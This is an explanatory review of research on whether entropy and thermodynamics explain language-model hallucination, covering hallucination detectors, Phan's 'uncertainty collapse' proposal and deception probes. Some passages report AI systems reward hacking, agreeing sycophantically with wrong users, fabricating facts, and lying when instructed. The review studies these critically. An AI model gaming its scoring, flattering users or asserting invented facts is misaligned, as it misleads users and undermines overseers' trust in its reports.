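The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors still fell on the "certain" side of the cut-off. The researchers counted only errors that the added text caused on questions the model could answer, so this range isn't an estimate for hallucinations in general.

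Post-training made these errors look more certain. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20 per cent of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version tuned to follow instructions, about 20 per cent had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model made errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

Some questions seem prone to confident errors however the prompt is worded. For one Llama model, 27 per cent of the trivia questions that produced a confident error with either prompt text did so with both. The overlap was under 4 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size.

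These results limit what any entropy detector can do, but they don't reverse the overall link between uncertainty and error. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, correct answers were more certain than errors at every cut-off, although many correct answers were uncertain.

### What happens in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order and often several at a time. In *TRE*, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested hallucination detectors on two such models, LLaDA and Dream, using trivia questions, questions that combine several facts, and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

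Semantic entropy did poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.56 for LLaDA and 0.63 for Dream. On the multiple-choice questions, it was no better than guessing for Dream. For LLaDA, its AUROC was 0.44, which means that wrong answers tended to have slightly lower semantic entropy than right ones, as the entropy claim predicts. This may be because a model with only a few options to choose from often picks the same wrong one.

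Weng and colleagues' own score also uses entropy, but measures it at a different moment. Each time the model fills in a blank, the software records how spread out the probabilities for that position were. It adds up these entropies for every step, giving more weight to later steps:

TRE = Σₜ (t / N) × (total entropy of the tokens filled in at step t)

N is the number of steps, so the weight rises from almost zero to 1. The average AUROC was 0.83 for LLaDA and 0.81 for Dream. On the multiple-choice questions where semantic entropy scored below 0.5, TRE scored 0.75 to 0.79 with high entropy as the warning sign. Entropy in these models can therefore still carry information about errors even when semantic entropy fails.

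To explain the score, Weng and colleagues compare text generation with spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms conflict. As a model fills in more blanks, the remaining ones must fit the choices already made. If those choices are incompatible, uncertainty builds up in the last few positions. They present this only as an analogy and leave a rigorous theory to future work.

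In their tests on LLaDA, the weighting by step, which the analogy is meant to justify, added very little. Without it, the AUROC on trivia questions fell from 0.822 to 0.811, and on the multiple-choice questions it didn't change. Replacing the entropy of the newly filled positions with the average entropy of all positions mattered much more, lowering the trivia AUROC to 0.640. TRE adds entropies up instead of averaging them, so part of its success may come from counting how many uncertain tokens an answer contains.

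### What "energy" means in a detector

In physics, energy is a measurable property of matter. Several hallucination detectors use the word for a number that software computes from a model's scores or internal activity. Besides *Semantic Energy* and *HalluField*, they include a method based on the model's attention, from Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, and one that borrows from neuroscience, from Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The table gives average AUROCs:

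| Source | What "energy" stands for | AUROC | Closest ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The chosen tokens' scores before softmax, with the sign reversed | 0.78 | 0.73 (semantic entropy) |
| Vu and colleagues | The model's surprise at the chosen tokens | 0.78 | 0.78 (semantic entropy) |
| Khazem | Numbers describing a network of attention links | 0.76 | 0.74 (four simple measures of the same network) |
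| Bhatt | No computed quantity | 0.87 | None |

The models and questions differ from row to row, so the AUROCs are comparable only within a row.

### Semantic Energy and the scores before softmax

Ma and colleagues wanted a signal that still works when all the samples agree. Their method samples and groups answers as semantic entropy does. Each token's energy is its score before softmax, with the sign reversed. An answer's energy is the average over its tokens, and a group's energy is the sum over its answers, divided by the total number of samples. They treat low energy as a sign of reliability.

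This raised the AUROC by 2.8 to 5.9 points compared with semantic entropy. On the questions with unanimous answers, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy is always zero on those questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, and any score with some information about errors would beat it.

A short calculation shows that the energy contains an ordinary probability score. At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula rearranges to

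z = ln p + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term is the logarithm of the token's probability. The second depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary and is all that the energy adds to the first. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy, not with the average token probability, so their results don't show whether the second term helps. In their one relevant ablation, a test that removes part of a method, they removed the grouping by meaning, and the energy score did worse. Some of its success therefore comes from a step it shares with semantic entropy.

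The second term also has no fixed zero point. In the customer-service example, adding 10 to all four scores would lower every option's energy by 10, but the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, would stay the same. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't strictly energies, and suggest that they behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise networks.

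In the same tests, a cut-off that accepted 95 per cent of the correct answers would also accept 64 to 75 per cent of the wrong ones. With semantic entropy, it would accept 70 to 79 per cent of the wrong ones.

### HalluField and the effect of raising the temperature

HalluField tests how an answer responds when the temperature rises. Vu and colleagues reason that a correct answer resembles a stable physical state with low energy, so heating changes it a lot. A hallucination already has high energy, so heating it makes less difference. The software asks the same question at a base temperature and at several higher ones, and combines the changes using a formula from thermodynamics:

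change in internal energy = change in free energy + change in (temperature × entropy)

Vu and colleagues use the total surprise at the tokens in an answer as the free energy, and the sum of the token entropies as the entropy. The average surprise at tokens drawn from a model's own probabilities is, by definition, the entropy of those probabilities. The two terms therefore measure the same thing on average at any one temperature, whereas free energy and entropy are separate quantities in physics.

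The formula also leaves important choices open. Vu and colleagues split the free-energy term into two parts and chose the weights by hand. They multiplied one part by the temperature and divided the other by the temperature squared, because the parts detected hallucinations best at different temperatures. They published no test of the ordinary surprise and entropy measurements without the thermodynamic formula.

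HalluField's average AUROC over the 36 combinations of models and questions was 0.776, nearly the same as semantic entropy's 0.779 and 6 points higher than that of entropy without grouping. HalluField needs no second language model, which makes the processing much faster. Adding semantic entropy to HalluField raised the average to 0.798, so the two scores probably detect partly different errors.

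### Thermodynamic formulas applied to attention

Khazem's method uses the model's internal attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes another. For each layer, the method averages these weights over the attention heads and treats the result as a network, with tokens as points and the averaged weights as links. It then calculates the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that reflect how well connected the network is.

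Khazem treats each eigenvalue λ as an energy level of an imaginary physical system and computes

free energy = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βλ)

In physics, β is the inverse of the temperature. Here it only determines which eigenvalues count most and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. The method computes the free energy, an entropy and a heat capacity at 20 values of β. It also computes the spectral form factor, a measure of how the eigenvalues are spaced, at 30 settings. This gives 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers. A simple classifier then learns from labelled answers which patterns in these numbers go with errors.

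Khazem's method had an average AUROC of 0.763 across six models and six benchmarks, compared with 0.639 for perplexity. That comparison favours Khazem's method, because it was trained on labelled answers and perplexity was not. Classifiers trained on simpler measurements of the same networks make a fairer comparison. One that used ten eigenvalues per layer reached 0.698, and one that used four simple measures reached 0.739, which is 0.024 below Khazem's method.

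The thermodynamic formulas are all functions of the eigenvalues, so they can't add information. They may still summarise the eigenvalues in a form a simple classifier can use more easily. In one check, giving the baseline 50 eigenvalues per layer instead of ten raised its AUROC only from 0.698 to 0.705, so extra eigenvalues alone don't explain the gain from the formulas.

Khazem also removed each quantity in turn. Without the spectral form factor, which comes from the mathematics of random matrices, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.762. Removing the free energy lowered it to 0.770, and removing the entropy lowered it to 0.787, the smallest drop of the four. But the starting figure of 0.798 doesn't match the 0.763 in the main results, although the paper describes both as averages over the same 36 combinations. A classifier trained only on Llama 3 8B also did unexpectedly well when applied to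 five other models. It averaged 0.82 to 0.85 on the six benchmarks, beating the classifiers in the main results on five of them. The size of the method's advantage is therefore uncertain.

A version that uses no labelled answers compares the spacing of the eigenvalues with that of random matrices, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71. Correct answers were closer than hallucinations to the random-matrix pattern on factual questions, but further from it on the two sets of maths problems. A user would therefore need labelled examples to know which pattern to treat as suspicious. If a physical law connected the pattern with truth, the relationship should not reverse between subjects.

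### A detector based on predictive coding

Predictive coding is a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. Bhatt's detector applies this idea to questions that come with a document. It compares the probability of the model's answer with and without the document in the prompt, and Bhatt calls the difference "uptake". High uptake suggests that the answer came from the document, so the detector counts it as evidence against hallucination.

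Other signals measure whether rewording a claim changes the verdict on it, and whether the reworded claim contradicts the answer. A fixed formula that combines the signals reached an AUROC of 0.80 on 200 examples, half of them hallucinations. A classifier trained on the basic signals reached 0.83, and adding three more signals raised this to 0.87. With so few examples, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. These methods were not compared with a plain probability score.

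Energy appears only in the explanation. Bhatt describes a factual answer as a low-energy state that the model reaches with little divergence, and a hallucination as a high-energy state that takes "work" because the model has to override the document. If uptake measured that work, high uptake would indicate a hallucination, but the detector treats low uptake as the sign of one.

The most useful signal in the trained classifiers was an adjusted version of uptake, which multiplies it by

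1 + 2 × (number of names, numbers and technical terms / number of tokens)

If three tokens in ten are of this kind, the multiplier is 1.6. The adjustment is based on the observation that factual errors tend to involve names and numbers, and it does not depend on a theory of energy.

One of Bhatt's signals didn't help to identify hallucinations. The detector prompted the model to explain a claim several times and measured how much the explanations overlapped, on the assumption that explanations of false claims would vary more. But models can explain a false claim as consistently as a true one, so neither consistent explanations nor consistent answers guarantee that a claim is true.

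### Why a good detector doesn't identify a cause

When a model has never learned someone's birthday, the missing fact causes both the high entropy and the false date. Entropy therefore predicts the error without causing it.

Setting the temperature to zero makes all ten samples agree, so the semantic entropy drops to zero. It can then no longer be used to detect the error, even though the answer is still wrong.

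Confident errors are the evidence most favourable to the entropy claim, because they are false answers with low entropy. But confident correct answers also have low entropy, and a score computed from the finished answer can't show why the model was confident. The model may have learned a false statement that many documents repeat, in which case the low entropy accurately reflects its training text. To support the claim, an experiment would have to show that some process lowered the model's uncertainty without adding information, and that blocking this process prevents the false answer.

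## The proposal that models hallucinate to escape uncertainty

In April 2026, Phan, an independent researcher, proposed that a post-trained model facing uncertainty moves to the nearest low-entropy continuation, whether or not that continuation is justified. Phan named this process "uncertainty collapse".

Phan uses the idea to connect three failures that researchers usually study separately: fabrication (stating invented facts), sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task). In Phan's account, the source of the uncertainty determines which failure occurs. A gap in knowledge leads to fabrication, a user's stated opinion leads to sycophancy, and an impossible task leads to reward hacking. Phan pictures a plateau with slopes on several sides, where blocking one slope sends the model down another.

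The main evidence for this proposal comes from steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic. Strengthening a direction associated with calm reduced reward hacking from about 65 to 10 per cent, but increased sycophancy. Weakening directions associated with warmth made the model less sycophantic but harsh. Phan reports no entropy measurements from these experiments, and a direction that represents warmth could affect both agreement and harshness even if the model has no drive towards certainty. Phan also cites researchers who suppressed sycophantic agreement without making models harsh, and accepts that the trade-off may partly reflect crude steering.

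### How confident words lead to more confidence

Suppose a user asks about research on a topic, and the model knows of none. At first, the model can continue in many ways, including by admitting that it doesn't know of any. If the reply starts with "The study was published in 2019 and found", the next tokens have to fit a sentence about a real study, even though the study may not exist. Phan calls this "autoregressive self-stabilisation" and acknowledges that the idea builds on the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues measured.

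Phan adds a role for post-training. A 2019 study by He and colleagues found that early errors do not always build up in base models, because the later predictions can return to normal. Phan argues that base models can recover because nothing in pretraining favours confidence, whereas post-training rewards confident replies and so discourages models from withdrawing a claim. But the models in that study were much smaller than current ones, and Phan doesn't know whether the result still holds. Early errors don't always lead to more errors in post-trained models either. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues falsified the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, the later sentences were as accurate as before.

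### The predicted signature

If Phan is right, token entropy should rise just before a fabrication and then drop sharply, while semantic entropy stays high. The model would assign high probability to one continuation of its current reply, but would produce a different fabrication if asked again. When a model has learned the answer, both entropies should be low.

The prediction covers only fabrications that vary between samples. When a model repeats the same falsehood every time, Phan attributes it to false information in the training data and treats it as a separate kind of failure. A well-founded but qualified answer can combine low token entropy with high semantic entropy, so identifying a fabrication also requires checking when the drop occurs and whether the answer is true.

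Much of this signature would appear without any drive towards certainty. If a model is asked for an unknown birthday and spreads its probability evenly across the possible dates, its token entropy rises at the month and the day, then collapses to almost zero at the full stop. Ten samples will usually give ten different dates, and so a semantic entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

A general rule lies behind this example. At a fixed temperature,

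semantic entropy ≤ entropy of the whole reply = average total of its token entropies

The inequality holds because the wording of a reply determines its meaning, so meanings can't vary more than wordings do. If a model's answers differ in meaning from one sample to the next, its replies must have some token entropy. In a short answer, that entropy will be concentrated where the model picks a name or date, and will fall afterward. A rise and fall in token entropy is therefore weak evidence for Phan's mechanism.

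### Predictions and what would refute them

Phan makes twelve predictions and describes the core ones as untested. These are the most relevant to hallucination:

| What to compare | Phan's prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated and well-supported answers | Only fabrications show a rise and sharp drop in token entropy | Fabrications have low entropy throughout, or supported answers show the same pattern |
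| Token and semantic entropy in fabrications that vary | Token entropy falls while semantic entropy stays high | The two always move together |
| Confident and hedged wording | Confident words lower later token entropy more | Confident words have no greater effect |
| Replies with and without a forced opening such as "I am uncertain about this, but" | The opening keeps token entropy up and reduces fabrication | Token entropy still collapses, or fabrication doesn't fall |
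| Base and post-trained versions of a model | Both entropies are high in the base model, but only semantic entropy in the post-trained one | The base model shows the same divergence |
| Early and late parts of a long, hedged reply | Doubt gives way to confidence | The reply stays calibrated throughout |

The forced opening is the most useful of these tests because it is designed to block the proposed cause. It is also one of the easiest to run, since it needs only an open model and a set of factual questions. Phan notes that a positive result would still be ambiguous, because the added words also change the tone of the prompt.

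### Evidence on the predictions

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the core predictions by December 2026, but several studies have measured parts of the pattern.

A few weeks before Phan's paper appeared, Liu (2026) compared base and post-trained models in *The Alignment Tax*, mainly using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Qwen3-14B, all the sampled answers had the same meaning on 1.0 per cent of questions in the base version and 28.5 per cent in the post-trained version. Post-training therefore lowered semantic entropy, which Phan expects to stay high.

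On questions where every answer agreed, token entropy still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. Liu concludes that post-training suppresses differences between samples more than it suppresses uncertainty about individual tokens, which is nearly the reverse of Phan's signature. The size of the effect depends on the training method. In one series of models, the share of questions with unanimous answers rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after fine-tuning on examples, and to 4.0 per cent after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Another series ended at only 0.5 per cent.

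These figures include correct answers, so they don't refute a prediction that is only about fabrication. But they weaken Phan's explanation of repeated falsehoods. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B had the same pretraining, yet only the post-trained one often repeated itself, so false pretraining data can't be the whole cause of the repetition.

Models also often repeat the same false answer when sampled several times. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39 to 99 per cent of hallucinations, depending on the dataset. Phan's signature could therefore cover at most 61 per cent of the hallucinations in one dataset and 1 per cent in another. When the sampled answers all agreed, false answers typically had higher token uncertainty than true ones in six of seven datasets, although the two groups overlapped heavily. *CrossHallu*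 (2026) similarly found that hallucinated answers from Qwen2.5 more often had high entropy, while the entropy of other answers clustered near zero. These results are evidence against the simpler claim that false answers have low token entropy. They are little help in testing the drop Phan predicts, because they don't track entropy from one token to the next.

When Kazei made Qwen3-1.7B begin its replies like refusals, the model went on to decline in only about a third of them. An uncertain opening may do little to change what follows, but this evidence is indirect because Kazei counted refusals and did not measure entropy.

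Phan's prediction that doubt fades has more support. Phan cites an experiment in which models debated one another and their average stated confidence rose from 73 to 83 per cent over the rounds. It rose from 50 to 57 per cent even when the researchers told the models they had exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning. But arguing for one side may be enough to make a model more confident. Zhao, Hooi and Ng's finding that longer reasoning can turn abstentions into false answers is closer to hallucination.

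### The problem of abstention

A consistent "I don't know" has almost no entropy on either measure, while random guesses at a birthday have high entropy on both. If models tended towards the lowest-entropy continuation, they would say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

Repeating the same phrase endlessly also keeps token entropy low. *From Loops to Oops*, a 2024 study, treats repetition, garbled text and hallucination as fallbacks that models use when uncertain. It found that as models become more advanced, they shift from repetition towards hallucination. A drive to minimise token entropy would not explain this shift, since repetition already has low entropy.

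Phan accepts the point about refusals, but replies that post-training discourages them. Graders trained on people's preferences tend to favour confident answers, and a refusal loses reward whenever a useful answer seemed possible. In Phan's view, post-training pushes models strongly towards assertion and keeps them from settling on "I don't know".

This reply makes the account consistent, but it hands most of the explanation to reward. Suppose a model can give only two replies about an unknown birthday, "I don't know" and "1 January", and starts with a probability of ½ for each. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 then has these results:

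| Reward | "1 January" (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 1 for the date, 0 for abstaining | 88 | 12 | 0.53 |
| 0 for the date, 1 for abstaining | 12 | 88 | 0.53 |

Both rewards lower entropy by the same amount, but one produces mostly false dates and the other mostly abstentions. When guesses are spread over all 365 dates, rewarding them raises entropy.

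Phan considers the simpler hypothesis that post-training rewards overconfidence and that this causes each of the three failures separately, but rejects it because suppressing one failure seems to increase another. That argument rests on the steering results and applies only to the link between the failures. The simpler hypothesis explains the facts about hallucination alone equally well. Entropy may still help explain why models seldom withdraw a false claim once they have started making it, since a reward for the finished reply doesn't specify what happens partway through.

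Post-training can also make abstention stable. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declined to answer by default, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "I don't know" is unstable for models in general.

### Hallucination as exam guessing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives a different account in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). He compares a hallucinating model to a student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam because wrong answers aren't penalized. The same student might leave a written question blank. Writing "John Smith" whenever a history exam asks for a name might be right once in 10,000 times, but most students would be too embarrassed to do it. Embarrassment doesn't deter models, so they guess even when the chance of being right is tiny.

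Alexander and Phan disagree about when models learn to guess. Alexander thinks the habit forms in pretraining and that post-training reduces it, while Phan blames post-training for making false confidence hard to escape. There is some evidence for each view. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person, when continuing plain text, but declined to do so in a chat. However, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems removed nearly all refusals. Post-training can evidently make a model guess more or less, depending on the reward.

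The exam comparison fits pretraining poorly. Cross-entropy rises whenever a model moves probability from the real next token to others, so pretraining does punish incorrect guesses, contrary to what Alexander writes. Pretraining also has no equivalent of leaving a question blank, because the model must spread its full probability over the vocabulary. The comparison works better for later training and for benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's preprint also compares models to students taking a hard exam.

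### Do hallucinating models show signs of deception?

To support the idea that models know they are guessing, Alexander cites research in which features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates, so the model fails a kind of lie-detector test. Alexander made a similar claim in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*, based on *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for dishonesty, and found a direction in the hidden states that separated them. They then used this direction to score each token of new replies.

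One of their examples shows why the score is hard to interpret. The model played a student who had secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. It truthfully reported a D-, but the detector registered slight dishonesty at that point. The model gave the grades A, B, C and D probabilities of 11.3, 11.6, 37.3 and 39.8 per cent, and the researchers took this as a sign that it might have lied. But those probabilities have an entropy of 1.78 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. The detector may have responded to uncertainty, which is also common when a model hallucinates.

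Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found a similar ambiguity when a model's answers conflicted with probes of its hidden states. In many cases, the probes were more accurate because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, although some researchers had interpreted such conflicts as lying.

Instructed lies also seem to depend on model components that ordinary errors don't need. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, chose questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers to about the model's ordinary error rate. The remaining errors apparently didn't depend on those heads, but there were few of them because the model usually answered these questions correctly.

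Other supposed signs of deception may reflect wording rather than deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) derived directions from models playing honest and deceptive characters. One direction, based on characters who falsely denied knowing things, flagged nearly every reply containing "I do not know", including truthful ones. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC reached 0.95 for kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 for new kinds.

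Even the labels in such studies are uncertain. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples, about a quarter of the labels changed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and don't have them. A detector's reaction to a hallucination is therefore poor evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

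Alexander's final position, more modest than the lie-detector claim suggests, is that the model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. The post was originally called "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded Alexander that a model with no better answer isn't lying. The final position fits errors about obscure subjects, which Cheang and colleagues could detect fairly well from hidden states, but not errors caused by strong associations, whose hidden states looked much like those of correct recall.

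### An experiment to separate reward from entropy

Reward and entropy usually change together in training, so separating them requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed. Researchers could invent many people, whose birthdays no model could know, and fine-tune copies of one model to guess a date half the time and abstain half the time. They could vary the entropy of the guesses by teaching some copies to give every person the same date and others to use all 365. They could vary the entropy of the abstentions by teaching some copies one standard refusal and others many refusals that give different reasons.

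Reinforcement learning would then reward any date or any abstention by a fixed amount, regardless of its wording. The table shows how the share of guesses should change if reward alone matters, if a drive towards low entropy alone matters, or if both do, as in Phan's account:

| Condition | Reward alone | Entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal entropy, guesses earn more | Rises | No change | Rises |
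| Equal entropy, abstentions earn more | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Equal reward, guesses have lower entropy | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Equal reward, abstentions have lower entropy | No change | Falls | Falls |

Alexander's account predicts the outcomes in the "reward alone" column. Existing studies cover only part of this design. Shi and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" on unsolvable problems but didn't match the entropy of answers and refusals. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) compared the calibration of Qwen3-8B without further training, after fine-tuning on trivia, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded sycophancy.

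The conditions with equal rewards would best test Phan's proposal. They would need many runs, because reinforcement learning can drift towards one reply by chance even when every reply gets the same reward. If the share of guesses consistently rose when guesses had lower entropy, reward could not explain the change.

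## Whether thermodynamics explains hallucination

The physical version of the entropy claim is based on an idea about living things. Objects left alone wear out and fall apart, but organisms keep themselves in order for years. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained how they do this without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Because an organism isn't isolated, it can lower its own entropy by taking in food and giving off heat and waste, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. By analogy, a system that predicts text might also resist disorder, and might produce a definite answer when it doesn't have one.

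The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave a related idea a mathematical form for brains, called the free-energy principle. To survive, an animal must keep what it senses within a narrow range, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees, so over time its average surprise has to stay low. That average is the entropy of its sensations. Brains can't compute surprise directly, so in Friston's account they reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

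free energy = surprise at the observation + KL divergence of the belief from the best possible belief

Suppose someone hears a noise at the door that either a cat or the wind could have caused, and the two were equally likely before the noise. The cat would make the noise with probability 0.4 and the wind with probability 0.1, so the overall probability of the noise is 0.25, which is a surprise of 2 bits. The best possible belief gives the cat a probability of 80 per cent. A listener with that belief has a free energy of 2 bits, while a listener who is certain it was the cat has 2.32 bits. Unwarranted certainty raises free energy even when it favours the more likely cause, just as it raises cross-entropy in pretraining.

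Friston's principle faces a difficulty like the one abstention poses for the entropy claim. Critics have asked why animals that minimise surprise don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston replies that an animal expects to eat and move, so starving in the dark would surprise it. This reply depends on what the animal expects, not on a general preference for low entropy.

An animal also keeps receiving observations that it didn't produce. If the listener opens the door and finds no cat, the belief changes. When a language model without a search tool writes an invented date, the date becomes part of its input, and no outside observation corrects it.

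### What softmax shares with physics

In a body at a fixed temperature, the probability of each microscopic arrangement falls exponentially with its energy:

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / kT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / kT)

This is the Boltzmann distribution, where T is the physical temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Johnson and colleagues point out that the formula becomes softmax if a token's energy is the negative of its score and kT is the temperature setting.

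Any theorem that follows from the formula alone therefore holds for language models too. One example is the identity

average energy − T × entropy = −T × ln (softmax denominator)

Physicists call this quantity the free energy, and Friston's version is named after it. For the customer-service assistant at a temperature of 1, the average energy is −1.99 and the entropy is 0.96 nats, so the left side is −1.99 − 0.96 = −2.95. The denominator was 19.13, and its logarithm is 2.95.

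These numbers would be the same if looking up the order were the wrong action. Bhatt describes hallucination as a high-energy state, but in softmax the token with the highest score always has the lowest energy, even when it begins a false sentence.

The shared formula also leaves out the physics that produces the Boltzmann distribution. A cup of tea reaches this distribution by exchanging energy with the room until the two are in equilibrium. A language model's probabilities have the same form because a programmer wrote the exponential function into the software. The second law concerns physical systems and doesn't follow from the formula, so it doesn't determine whether a model's token entropy rises or falls.

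### Free energy in post-training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the form of a free energy too. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write its objective as

average energy + β × KL divergence from the starting model

where the energy is the reward with its sign reversed, and training makes the total as small as possible. In this formula β acts as the temperature, although one line of the paper calls it the inverse. The best solution is the exponential reweighting by reward that applies to any training of this kind.

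Li and Liu use this form to ask whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing behaviour more common. For two replies, a and b, the formula gives

ln [p(a) / p(b)] = ln [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

A rare reply overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the initial gap in log-probability between them. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 1 per cent of the time and guesses 99 per cent of the time, and β is 0.1. If "I don't know" earns 0.3 points more than a guess, its share rises to 17 per cent. An advantage of 0.4 raises it to 36 per cent, 0.5 to 60 per cent and 0.6 to 80 per cent. A modest change in reward can therefore cause what looks like a sudden change in behaviour. The same arithmetic applies if guesses are rare at first and earn the higher reward.

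The free-energy form can describe training towards truth or falsehood equally well. For fine-tuning on examples, Li and Liu work backwards, asking what energy would make the solution match the examples:

energy = −β × ln (probability in the examples / probability in the starting model)

This gives an energy for any set of examples, accurate or invented, as long as the starting model assigns each reply a nonzero probability. Nobody can predict hallucination from the free energy without first specifying the reward or the examples, and those already determine whether the model will guess.

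Li and Liu respond to the objection that their physics language is only a metaphor. They argue that the objective really has this mathematical structure and that its solution is a Boltzmann reweighting. But they don't assume that training reaches thermodynamic equilibrium or that every jump in performance is a phase transition, and they call the language "only an organizing principle". Their argument is a sound defence of using the language, but it doesn't support the idea that a physical drive causes false answers.

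The entropy term also has the wrong sign for the entropy claim. Physical free energy is E − TS, where S is the entropy, so minimising it favours higher entropy. A physical system concentrates in a few states because those states have low energy, and the counterpart of low energy in post-training is high reward.

### Phase transitions and the shift to nonsense

A phase transition is a sharp change in a system's overall behaviour as a variable such as temperature passes a critical value. For example, a magnet loses its magnetism when heated past a certain point. Several groups have looked for phase transitions in language models by varying the temperature setting.

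Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima generated text with a small Pythia model, labelled each word's part of speech, and measured how strongly a proper noun at one place in the text predicted another further on (*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, 2024, revised June 2026). At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation never died away with distance, because the text kept repeating phrases such as "The number of schools in the United States". At 1.6, it faded quickly and the text was incomprehensible.

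Near a temperature of 1, the correlation followed a power law, falling by about 13 per cent each time the distance doubled. Correlations in human writing also follow a power law, and the model's text was most like human writing near this temperature. The transition appeared only after roughly a hundred training steps, so the model acquired it from the training text. Larger models gave similar results.

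*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) reports that output turned to nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2 in Qwen2.5 models of every size tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers computed an "energy" from the vectors that represent the tokens, and took low energy as a sign of strong links between words. Above the transition, this energy fell again in models of up to 3 billion parameters but stayed high in those with 7 billion or more. The researchers conclude that only the larger models recognise their output as nonsense. The energy curve alone is weak evidence for this, because energy measures how the vectors align, not whether a model can judge a text.

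Other researchers place the transition at different temperatures. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) puts it at about 0.8. Bahamondes reported one at about 0.1 in an earlier study of GPT-2, according to *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026). Johnson and colleagues sorted 12,000 texts from 11 models by how repetitive they were and found that the balance shifted away from repetition at about 0.52.

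| Source | What changes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Bahamondes | Output becomes almost deterministic below this point | 0.1 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Varied texts outnumber repetitive ones | 0.52 |
| *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* | Correlations between distant words change form | 0.8 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Repetition gives way to incomprehensible text | 1.0 |
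| Sun and Haghighat | Meaningful text gives way to nonsense | 1.2 |

These figures come from different models and measurements, so they may not describe the same transition. Power-law correlations also don't prove that a transition exists. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* found them in artificial languages with no apparent critical temperature.

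A simple calculation shows why nonsense can appear abruptly as the temperature rises. Suppose that at each step one sensible token scores 18 points above each of 100,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 1, the sensible token's weight is exp(18), or about 66 million, against a combined weight of 100,000 for the rest. A 100-token passage then has a 14 per cent chance of containing an unsuitable token. At a temperature of 1.2, the sensible token's weight falls to exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and the chance rises to 95 per cent. Once an unsuitable token is in the text, the model has to continue from it, which makes the problem worse. In physics terms, this is an effect of entropy, because the unsuitable tokens' large number makes up for their low individual weights. But it comes from too much entropy, so it doesn't support the claim that too little entropy causes hallucination.

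### Why nonsense is not hallucination

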